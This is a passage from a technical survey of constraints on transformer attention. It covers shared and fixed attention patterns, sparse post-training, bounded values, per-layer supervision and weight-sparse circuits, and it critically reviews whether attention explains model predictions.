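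The best-matching heads in Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B had an average similarity of 0.954. For a small Llama model and Qwen2-72B, the average was only 0.568, and patterns could not be copied directly between them because they split text into different tokens. Attention sinks may explain much of the 0.954 figure. When the source was Qwen2-0.5B, one of its heads was usually the best match for more than 1,200 of Qwen2-72B's 5,120 heads, which suggests that this head's pattern is very generic.

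Replacing the patterns in the second half of Qwen2-72B's layers with those from the 7-billion-parameter source model raised perplexity from 8.5 to 11.2. Using patterns from the smallest source model raised it to 13.2. After fine-tuning the small model, Zhao and colleagues report almost no loss on their benchmarks with 30% of the layers replaced. However, they measured the savings with 50% replaced, which lowered quality, shrank the KV cache by 22% and raised throughput by 10 to 11%.

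The most similar layers were again not the safest to replace. Layers in the first half of Qwen2-72B, except the first two, had the closest matches in the small model, but replacing layers from the end backwards gave a lower perplexity than replacing the most similar ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that errors from early layers build up through the later ones. A successor, *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026), therefore recomputes the first one to three layers and borrows patterns only for the layers after them.

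### Sharing positions instead of weights

Most work since 2025 uses a weaker constraint, in which layers share only the list of tokens they may attend to. Each layer still computes its own attention weights over that list. This suits sparse attention, where each token attends to a small selection of earlier tokens.

The main example is DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In each layer, a small component called an indexer scores all earlier tokens and selects 2,048 of them, and attention runs only on those. The indexer does little computation per token, but it has to score the whole text. Zan and colleagues found that at about a million tokens, it accounts for 90% of a layer's running time during generation.

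Other methods run full attention in a few "anchor" layers instead of using an indexer, and the following layers reuse the tokens selected there. *Kascade* (2025) reports that for most pairs of nearby layers, the top tokens from one layer receive more than 98% as much attention in the other layer as that layer's own top tokens would. *Less Is More* (2025) gives all heads the same list of tokens, while *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) gives each head the list from the most similar head in the anchor layer.

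Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IndexCache*, removed indexers from a 47-layer model with 30 billion parameters. On texts of 200,000 tokens, adjacent layers shared 70 to 100% of their selections, while early and late layers shared at most 40%. To decide which indexers to keep, they started with all of them and tested the removal of each one on a fixed set of texts. They removed the one whose loss hurt next-token prediction least, then repeated the search. The table gives average scores on five long-context benchmarks, without any retraining:

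| Indexers kept | Evenly spaced | Chosen by prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| 1/2 | 47.4 | 50.3 |
| 1/4 | 43.0 | 49.9 |
| 1/8 | 35.3 | 46.1 |

Keeping only a quarter of the indexers cut the time to process a 200,000-token prompt from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds. Results were similar for the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5, which scored 78.4 with all its indexers, 78.0 with a well-chosen quarter and 72.7 with an evenly spaced quarter.

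### Why similarity is a poor guide

Bai and colleagues had first tried to choose which indexers to keep by similarity. For each pair of layers, they compared the later layer's attention output under its own selection with its output under the earlier layer's selection, then computed the arrangement with the highest total similarity. With half the indexers kept, this arrangement averaged 49.8 on three benchmarks, no better than even spacing (50.7) and well below the full model (54.0).

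Their explanation is that a similarity score measures how much two selections overlap but not which tokens are missing. A missing token may matter a great deal to a later layer.

In LongCat, adjacent layers shared 57% of their top tokens, and a layer that used its neighbour's selection still covered 93% of its own attention. Some of the 57% overlap would be expected by chance. If each layer selected the usual 2,048 tokens from the roughly 7,200 available on average, random selections would share nearly 30%. The 93% is also high partly because it includes the sink and the recent tokens, which receive most of the attention anyway.

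Zan and colleagues then tested whether the model could retrieve a particular line from a text of 128,000 tokens:

| Sharing between layers | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pairs, no retraining for sharing | 70% |
| Pairs, indexer trained for both layers | 96% |
| Groups of four, indexer trained for all four | 82% |

The trained pairs did about as well as full attention. The groups of four did much worse, although their training loss was within 0.002 of the full-attention model's. Average prediction loss on mixed texts can therefore miss damage that appears only when one distant token matters.

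In the trained versions, each remaining indexer learns to predict the attention of every layer it serves. Bai and colleagues used the same method and proved that it is equivalent to training the indexer to predict the average of those layers' attention distributions. With retraining, a model that kept only every fourth indexer still scored 50.6, compared with 51.0 for one that kept them all, so Bai and colleagues consider it safe for four layers to share an indexer. Zan and colleagues chose to share each indexer between two layers, and suggest that differences in architecture and text length may explain the disagreement. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 use one indexer for every four sparse-attention layers.

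Another remedy is to pass on a longer list of tokens and let each layer select from it. *Prism Attention* (2026) does this after finding that the overlap with an anchor layer changes with distance, so a fixed list of 128 tokens misses some that later layers need. Most of the missing tokens ranked just outside the anchor's top 128.

### Replacing a head with a fixed pattern

A head that always attends to the previous token does not need queries and keys, because a fixed table could hold its attention weights. You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) applied this idea to translation models, using hard-coded Gaussian (bell-shaped) attention. *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers* (Thornton, 2026) instead searches trained models for heads that already have a fixed pattern.

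A pattern is positional if each weight depends only on the distance between the two tokens. To test for this, Thornton averages a head's pattern over four texts, cut to 64 tokens, and then averages the result with its own transpose to get a symmetric matrix R. Let π be a shift that moves every position along by some number of places, with the last ones wrapping round to the start. If R depends only on distance around this circle, shifting before or after applying R gives the same result, so πR − Rπ is zero. The criterion measures how far a head is from this:

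δ = average of ‖πR − Rπ‖/(‖π‖ ‖R‖) over all shifts, divided by the same average for a random matrix

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. A head counts as positional if its δ is below 0.5 and as a content head if its δ is above 0.9.

The replacement gives every pair of tokens at the same distance the same weight, the average along the corresponding diagonal of the pattern, and then rescales each row to sum to one. For "The cat sat", the averages at distances 0, 1 and 2 are 0.47, 0.45 and 0.7, so the last row changes from (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) to (0.43, 0.28, 0.29). The fit is poor because this head has a sink, which depends on a token's absolute position and not on distance.

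Few heads qualify. In this table, a perplexity ratio of 1 means no change, and each control replaced as many content heads as there were positional ones:

| Model | Positional heads | Perplexity ratio, positional heads fixed | Control: uniform attention | Control: each head's own average pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 5 of 72 (6.9%) | 1.017 | 1.444 | 1.015 |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 of 144 (4.9%) | 1.025 | 1.889 | 0.998 |
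| GPT-2 Medium | 4 of 384 (1.0%) | 1.000 | 1.015 | 1.001 |
| GPT-2 Large | 11 of 720 (1.5%) | 0.997 | 1.054 | 1.001 |

Most of the loss in GPT-2 Small came from one head close to the threshold, and fixing only the other six caused a 0.3% loss. The method also worked on Gemma-2-2B, a more recent model, where fixing 10 of 208 heads gave a ratio of 0.998. Phi-3-mini had only 2 positional heads out of 1,024.

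The last column of the table complicates the interpretation, because it shows that the content heads with the highest δ could also do without queries and keys, as long as each kept its own average pattern. Thornton acknowledges this and presents the criterion as a way to find heads whose pattern compresses to one number per distance, instead of one per pair of positions. The content heads' average patterns were far from uniform, which is consistent with attention sinks. Uniform attention would remove those sinks, which could explain why it did so much damage.

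An average pattern can also hide how a head's attention depends on the text. Head 1 of layer 0 is the most clearly positional head in GPT-2 Small, and head 5 of that layer also counts as positional. Earlier analysis found that both attend to copies of the current token. In a 64-token text, most tokens appear only once, so these heads would attend mainly to the current token itself, and their average patterns would lie mostly along the diagonal and look positional. Replacing their patterns with fixed ones did little harm on six texts, but this may not hold for long texts with many repetitions.

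The practical gain is small so far. Fixing seven heads in GPT-2 Small saves 3.2% of the attention computation. GPT-2 Large with 11 fixed heads generated text about 5% more slowly than the original because the software had to handle those heads separately.

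## Constraints meant to make attention readable

Sharing or fixing attention patterns mainly saves computation, while other constraints aim to make a model easier for people to understand. Training rewards accurate predictions whether the model computes them simply or spreads the work over dozens of heads, so several researchers have added a pressure towards simplicity. They constrain different parts of attention and measure readability in different ways.

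### Removing connections from a trained model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing language models to use as few connections between tokens as possible. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so they added a gate for each pair of tokens, which is either open (1) or closed (0). Each gate opens at random, with a probability that depends on the same query and key as the attention score:

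probability that the gate from token j to token i opens = sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ)

output = (G ⊙ A)V

Here G is the table of gates and A is the ordinary softmax pattern. Each open gate counts as an edge.

In "The cat sat", the scaled scores for "sat" were 1.95, 0 and 0.69. If queries and keys have 64 entries, the dot products before scaling are 8 times larger, or 15.6, 0 and 5.5. The gates open with probabilities of about 1, 0.5 and 0.996, so the row has 2.5 edges on average. If the gate for "cat" closes, the weights become 0.7, 0 and 0.2. The method does not rescale them, so they sum to 0.9.

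To remove an edge reliably, training has to push its dot product well below zero. At −5, the gate opens less than 1% of the time. A head can also close all its gates and output nothing, so it no longer needs an attention sink. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the start-of-text token was close to zero from layer 5 onwards.

Training looks for the smallest expected number of edges that keeps the prediction loss at or below a target τ. In practice, it minimises this sum:

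expected number of edges + λ × (loss − τ)

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes poor predictions. It rises when the loss is above the target and falls when the loss is below it, so training keeps removing edges until the loss reaches the target. The gates allow exact zeros, but only training keeps the number of edges low, so this is a soft constraint.

GPT-2 had an original loss of 3.48 and a target of 3.50, while OLMo-7B had an original loss of 2.25 and a target of 2.29. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. Loss increases of 0.02 and 0.04 raise perplexity by about 2% and 4%, although Draye and colleagues describe the result as retaining the original loss. Retraining on a single GPU took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B.

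GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its edges and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. These percentages could refer to all n² entries of a pattern or only to the n(n + 1)/2 pairs that the causal mask permits, and the paper doesn't specify which. The table converts them both ways. It also includes a preliminary test on LLaMA 3.2 1B, assuming texts that fill its window of 8,192 tokens:

| Model | Text length | Edges kept | Edges per head, if the total is permitted pairs | Edges per head, if the total is all entries |
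|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.22% | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 578 | 1,153 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 8,192 | about 0.4% | about 134,000 | about 268,000 |

Similar percentages therefore describe very different patterns. Counting only permitted pairs, a head has about 0.07 edges per token in GPT-2, 1.1 in OLMo-7B and 16 in LLaMA 3.2 1B. All 144 heads of GPT-2 together have about 660 edges on a 64-token text, few enough for a person to look through. A single head of OLMo-7B has nearly as many on a 512-token text.

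The LLaMA test shows that the method can preserve long-range retrieval. On two tests of finding a piece of information hidden in a long text, the sparse model scored 91.9% and 92.2%, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for an ordinary model with the same extra training.

### Smaller circuits, but in a different model

Draye and colleagues then compared how many heads each model needs for a given task. They ranked the heads by activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on an altered prompt. They then selected heads from the top of the ranking until these accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

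In one example, the prompt is a string of letters followed by the same string without its last letter, which the model has to supply. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads for this task, while the sparse one needed 9. The sparse model's heads also had cleaner patterns, in which each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance, as expected of induction heads on a repeated string.

Other tasks included choosing the right name after "Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" and completing a date range with a later year. Across these tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The reduction in edges follows almost automatically from the sparsity of the models, since the sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer edges in total and the sparse OLMo-7B about 230 times fewer. The reduction in heads is better evidence,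 although some heads in the sparse GPT-2 are almost entirely inactive.

Fewer edges also make it easier to study why a head attends where it does. For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Draye and colleagues traced the keys of those five heads to features for both "opposite" and "large". Computing a graph of these influences took minutes instead of hours, because a closed gate has no influence to calculate.

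These graphs rely on cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward networks using features that are mostly inactive on any given input. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same answers. The graphs could therefore misrepresent how a model computes its answers, even if its attention is sparse.

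When Draye and colleagues compared each sparse head's edges with the same number of top weights in the corresponding original head, only 5 to 10% matched, against 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. Among the most important heads for a task, 40 to 50% were the same in both models. Retraining moved much of the computation elsewhere, so a circuit found in the sparse model is weak evidence about the original. Draye and colleagues accept this, and say that preserving the original circuits was not their goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes the sparse model as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise, but if they were, retraining should mostly have kept the important edges and deleted the rest. No one seems to have independently replicated Draye and colleagues' results yet.

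### Values that act as detectors

A sparse pattern shows where a head reads, but not what it moves. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, left the attention pattern alone and constrained the values:

value = sigmoid(W x)

Here x is the token's vector and W is the usual value matrix. Each entry of the value vector, which Oskin calls a channel, now lies between 0 and 1. It can act as a detector that is near 1 when some feature is present in the token and near 0 when it is absent. This adds no parameters, and the output projection can still use the detectors in any way.

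Oskin had first tried constraining each head's output instead, tying it to the model's vocabulary so that anyone could see which words the head promotes. This failed because the values collapsed to constants. The heads could lower the loss most easily by promoting common words everywhere, which requires no information about the text.

Bounded values are not necessarily clear detectors, so Oskin added two penalties to the training loss:

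sparsity penalty = 0.001 × Σ v

crispness penalty = 0.003 × Σ v(1 − v)

The first pushes every value towards 0. The second pushes each value towards the nearer of 0 and 1, since v(1 − v) is 0.25 at v = 0.5 and 0 at both ends. The sparsity penalty would not work on ordinary values, because the model could divide them all by 10 and multiply the output projection by 10, which would cut the penalty without changing the head's output. With a sigmoid, a value can only approach 0 if the detector switches off.

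A second design combines detectors logically. It computes two sets of bounded values, a and b, and uses ab ("a and b") and a(1 − b) ("a but not b") as the head's values. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the head's values are 0.18 and 0.72.

Oskin trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters and classed a channel as selective if it met two conditions. It had to vary across tokens (a variance of at least 0.003), and it had to be within 0.1 of either 0 or 1 on more than half of them. This table gives the percentage of selective channels:

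| Design | Heads constrained | Sparsity penalty only | Crispness penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detectors | Half | 58 | 53 | 57 |
| Plain detectors | All | 44 | 46 | 59 |
| Logical combinations | Half | 60 | 44 | 38 |
| Logical combinations | Three quarters | 62 | 48 | 45 |
| Logical combinations | All | 60 | 56 | 54 |

The headline range of 44 to 62% comes from the models with only the sparsity penalty, and the full range is 38 to 62%. Using both penalties together harmed the logical design because "a and b" is already rarely true, and pushing a and b down as well left many channels permanently off.

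Selective channels became more common with depth. They were rare in the first layers and made up 70 to 95% of channels in the deepest ones. Some had recognisable meanings. One channel in layer 6 responded most to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to words for people.

"Selective" is a loose standard for readability. A channel can pass if it is near zero on 60% of tokens and takes unrelated intermediate values on the rest. When all heads had plain detectors and both penalties, only 0.1% of values exceeded 0.9. That is too few to produce the required variance in a typical channel, so most of the variation must come from intermediate values. The crispness penalty also directly rewards part of what the measure counts. Oskin judged that only about half of the selective channels sampled had a clear meaning, which would be roughly a fifth to a third of all channels. Ordinary heads can't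 be compared on this measure because their values have no upper or lower limit.

Oskin's claim that the constrained models predict about as well as an ordinary model holds for most versions, but not clearly for the simplest one, which constrains every head with plain detectors. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity was 146 with both penalties and 190 with the sparsity penalty alone, against 109 for the ordinary model. A model with plain detectors in nine of the twelve heads in each layer failed to train. The three ordinary heads had to supply whatever the bounded ones could not, and in some layers their outputs grew to more than 100 times the size of the others'.

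Oskin also combined the logical design with readable feed-forward networks. Only 30 to 35% of attention channels were then selective, and those in the early layers became constant. After a second pass through the training data, the ordinary model did slightly better on all three reported measures. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

### Training against backup heads

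A head with a clear pattern may still be unnecessary. When researchers remove a head that seems important, other parts of the model often compensate, so the output barely changes. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the Hydra effect. The residual stream makes it possible, since later layers take it as input and can add what the removed head would have contributed. GPT-2, for instance, has backup name mover heads that become active when the main ones are removed.

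Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried to train a model without such backups. The model combines three changes:

- It splits the residual stream into a part that permanently holds the token's original vector and a part to which the layers add their outputs.
- It has output gates like those of Qiu and colleagues.
- It has to predict the next token after every layer, not only after the last.

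The third change adds five terms to the loss of the six-layer model:

total loss = final loss + 0.1 × (1/6 × loss after layer 0 + 2/6 × loss after layer 1 + … + 5/6 × loss after layer 4)

The extra losses are meant to make each layer improve the prediction itself rather than depend on later layers to do so. The control model has the same split stream and gates but only the final loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra losses.

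Kerce removed pairs of heads from the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The tasks were keeping a word's capitalisation, choosing the right gender for a pronoun, and Winograd problems, which require general knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to.

| Task | Test cases | Change with per-layer losses | Change in control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
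| Gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Kerce summarises these results as effects 5 to 23 times larger than in the control. The 23 comes from dividing by the control's estimated effect of 0.05%, which is too uncertain to give a meaningful ratio. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12% to 0.23%. If the true value were 0.23%, the ratio would be 5, and if it were 0.01%, the ratio would be 115. The interval for the other model, from −0.38% to 3.12%, also includes zero, so neither model shows a clear average effect. Removing these heads also slightly improved the answers, whereas removing useful heads would make them worse.

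The other two ratios are based on very few cases. There were eight capitalisation prompts, so a fall of 91 percentage points in the probability for one of them could produce the whole average of −11.4%. A heatmap in the same paper gives different values for that task, −2.7% and −0.7%. The largest effect in the heatmap is in the control, where removing the heads that track people and things lowered performance on the gender task by 3.3%, compared with 0.2% in the model with per-layer losses. The control should not show this drop if it reliably compensates for missing heads.

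The spread of the Winograd results is better evidence. The standard deviation across the 50 cases was 6.32% with per-layer losses and 0.63% in the control, so individual predictions depended much more on the removed heads. Scaling the same heads between 0 and 1.5 times their normal strength also changed capitalisation smoothly, over a range about four times as wide as in the control. Both findings suggest less redundancy, which, as Kerce recognises, can make a model easier to steer but also more fragile.

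Per-layer losses also raised the share of predictions that were final within the first two layers, from 5% in the control to 26%. This is partly a direct result of the training method, because the extra losses train early layers to produce vectors that the output matrix can convert into predictions, and the control has no such losses. Both models were small, with 36 heads each, and were trained on school texts.

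### Models that share keys and values

Grouped-query attention is a constraint that many language models already have. Several heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache. Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention pattern.

In *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), this sharing appears to make circuits more concentrated. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of six or seven heads share them. The measure was how many heads had to be removed, starting with the most important, to destroy 80% of the performance on a task:

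| Model | Choosing the right name | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the repeated-sequence task, so its entry there means little. The test used only facts that all three models in a family knew. When it used all the facts that Pythia-6.9B knew, removing 4 heads instead of 93 was enough, so the count depends heavily on the questions. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight removals for facts, but its results table gives one.

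The counts also may not be comparable between the families, because removing a shared value affects every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-7B, six such removals could disable up to 42 heads, more than the 28 removed from Pythia-6.9B.

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in layer 0. Every later layer uses layer 0's output, so removing a head there could damage the model's representation of text in general. Removing random heads from middle layers did no harm, but that doesn't rule out general damage from removing a head in layer 0. A better control would remove the layer 0 head and test the model on unrelated text.

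Even if the difference in concentration is real, grouped-query attention may not be the cause. Venkatesh points out that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. The factual prompts were also plain sentences for Pythia but questions for Qwen. Isolating the effect would require two models trained identically except for the use of grouped-query attention.

### Making the weights sparse

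Attention can also become readable as a by-product of simplifying the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the learned weights are zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero. This is a hard constraint on the learned weights, but it doesn't limit which tokens a head may attend to.

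The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activity. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

One circuit determines whether a string is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. The first feed-forward network produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that the token is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections, and explains both where the head attends and what it moves.

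Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested. One head has queries close to zero, so it attends about equally to all tokens. Its value detects open brackets, so its output is roughly the share of tokens that are open brackets. A second head uses this share in its query and compares it with an attention sink, so it switches on only when the share is high enough.

Gao and colleagues used this description to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists, because two open brackets make up 20% of 10 tokens but only 2% of 100. It did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A penalty on edges would discourage the first head's almost uniform pattern, yet people could understand that pattern well enough to predict a mistake.

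Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they have not managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping it interpretable. They conclude that the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two at each layer. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's answer too, but this result is preliminary.

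*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on a third. But the circuits didn't always match what the full model was doing. In one task, the model had to follow a clause about Rita with "she". In the full model, a head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the extracted circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the values left in it were close to zero except at names.

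Drori also searched for circuits for a meaningless task, in which "is" should follow male names and "when" should follow female ones. The search found one with about 30 components and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 components for the real pronoun task. A small circuit that gives the right answers can therefore be partly a product of the search. Drori blames the extraction method, not sparse training itself. Drori removed components by setting them to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

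In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters, without choosing tasks in advance. They tested each rule on new text by keeping the weight only where the rule applied. This worked reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. They sampled weights only from feed-forward networks, so it's unclear whether the weights that produce attention patterns are equally readable.

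### Different meanings of "readable"

| Method | What it constrains | When it applies | Main cost | What counts as readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse post-training | Number of edges between tokens | After ordinary training | Slightly higher loss and 7 to 14 days on one GPU | A task needs few heads and edges |
| Bounded values | Range of each value entry | From the start of training | Worse predictions in some versions, and one that failed to train | Channels vary with the text and are mostly near 0 or 1 |
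| Per-layer losses | Predictions after every layer | From the start of training | Extra computation in training and less redundancy | Removing a head changes the output |
| Shared keys and values | Number of separate keys and values | Usually from the start of training, to save memory | None added for readability | Removing few heads breaks a task |
| Sparse weights | Number of nonzero weights | From the start of training | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | A task needs a small circuit that people can describe |

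A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A head with a single edge is easy to plot, but the vector it moves may be impossible to interpret. A head whose values are clear detectors can still spread its attention over a thousand tokens. In the tests for per-layer losses and for shared keys and values, damage from removing a head counts as a good sign. That damage shows that the head matters but not what it does, so a layer 0 head would count as highly readable just because the model fails without it.

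The description of the nested-list circuit passed a stricter test, because researchers used it to predict an error they had not yet seen. They chose this circuit because it seemed simple, and each of the three circuits they studied in detail took a researcher about a day.

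## Testing a constraint against what the model does

Claims about an attention constraint need different tests depending on what they assert. If the claim is that the constraint holds in a trained model, measuring attention patterns on many texts is enough. If the claim is that a designer can impose the constraint with little loss in performance, researchers have to enforce it and measure the loss. If the claim is that the constraint explains or predicts what the model does, they have to use it to predict how the output will respond to some change, and then make that change.

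Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the others. GPT-2 Small predicted text just as well after Thornton froze some of its content heads at their average attention patterns, but that result doesn't show what those heads do.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether a head's attention to a word shows that the model gave its answer because of that word. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models built on a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and the model makes its prediction from the average. If such a model calls a film review negative and gives the word "waste" the most attention, "waste" may not be the reason for the prediction.

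"Attention is not Explanation" compared the attention weights with the effect of deleting each word. The rank correlation was about 0.3 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. Shuffling the weights at random among the words of a film review containing the word "waste" changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. For the same review, it found a set that emphasised "was" and gave the same answer.

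Hospital records showing that a patient had diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights did change the prediction for these records, probably because the evidence was in a few telltale words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search for alternative attention weights had too much freedom. An average film review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so many different weightings of the words can produce the same output. The search also chose new weights for each review separately, without showing that any one model would produce them all. Even if another explanation exists, the original may still be correct.

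"Attention is not not Explanation" compared models with learned attention to models whose attention was fixed at equal weights. Learned attention hardly improved performance on two news datasets. On one of them, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with equal weights. Such datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions. The paper then trained a single adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. On film reviews, its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention weights was 0.41, out of a possible 0.69. So a single model can nearly reproduce another's predictions with quite different attention.

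But the original weights did contain information. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave several sets of weights to a simple model that reads each word without its context, using a more extreme adversary than the one above:

| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
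| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

On a third dataset, about anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation only has to be plausible or must also be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) uses the same distinction and argues that observation alone cannot establish faithfulness.

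Recent work has moved the dispute to transformers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head of four language models. At the strongest setting, these tokens received 16 to 24% more attention. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly, and OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B also got worse, though it was tested with only two seeds.

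This is weaker evidence against attention than it seems. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase only for tokens five positions back, but the distances that mattered most were 40 to 90 positions. The increase was also surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to the unboosted tokens by 7.4, so within a single row, a gain of 16 to 24% would mean the boosted tokens had about 80% of the attention before the boost.

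They also report that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. Yet in their main comparison, the model whose attention fell less retrieved the right fact more often, as one would expect if the rate mattered. Over 80 tokens, attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and OPT retrieved the right fact 84% of the time, against 58.5% for LLaMA.

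Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, showed that attention weights can predict what a model relies on if someone first works out which heads to trust. Their score for a piece of text is a weighted sum:

score = θ₁ × (attention from head 1) + θ₂ × (attention from head 2) + …

Learning the coefficients θ required removing random parts of the input and measuring how much the probability of the model's answer changed, with 32 removals for each of 2,000 examples. On new examples, the scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that run many removals for every example. Simply averaging the heads worked poorly for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses per-head attention in a similar way to estimate which parts of an image a model relies on.

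A head with a high coefficient doesn't necessarily cause the answer, since it may just attend to the same tokens as another head that causes it. Still, this method makes attention weights somewhat useful as evidence, which plotting them alone does not.

### How far a changed row can move the output

Suppose a constraint changes a row of attention weights from a to a′ while the values v stay the same. The change in the head's output is:

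new output − old output = Σ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) vⱼ

The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. If e is the total absolute change in the row, Σ |a′ⱼ − aⱼ|, then:

length of change ≤ Σ |a′ⱼ − aⱼ| × ‖vⱼ‖ ≤ e × (largest value norm)

With e = 0.1 and a largest norm of 2, the output changes by at most 0.2. Since both rows sum to one, e = 0.1 means that 0.05 of the attention has moved between tokens. If it moves from a token with value (2, 0) to one with value (−2, 0), the output changes by exactly 0.2, so a tighter bound would require more information about the values.

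If all the values are identical, the output doesn't change, however much attention moves. This may partly explain why shuffling attention had so little effect in the BiLSTM models, where every word's vector can contain information about the whole text.

The bound covers a single head. The output projection can amplify the change, and changes from several heads add up. In the next layer, the queries, keys and values all differ.

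A sharply focused head can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose a later head scores two tokens by multiplying one entry of each by 20. Entries of 1.0 and 0.9 give scores of 20 and 18, so the first token receives 88% of the attention. If the earlier change raises the second entry by 0.2, to 1.1, its score becomes 22 and the second token receives 88% instead. If the tokens' values are 2 and −2, the head's output moves from about 1.5 to about −1.5, a change about 15 times as large as the original 0.2.

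*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) reports such jumps in models trained to add numbers. Changing the lengths of internal vectors by up to about 10% made a focused head switch to a different token in about 1% of cases. Later layers can also shrink a change, for instance when normalisation divides a very long stream vector by its length. Multiplying worst-case bounds across layers, as in the Lipschitz models, usually gives a number too large to be useful, so the effect on the whole model has to be measured.

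### Removing a component

The simplest measurement is ablation. Researchers run the model normally, run it again with one head's output replaced, and compare the predictions.

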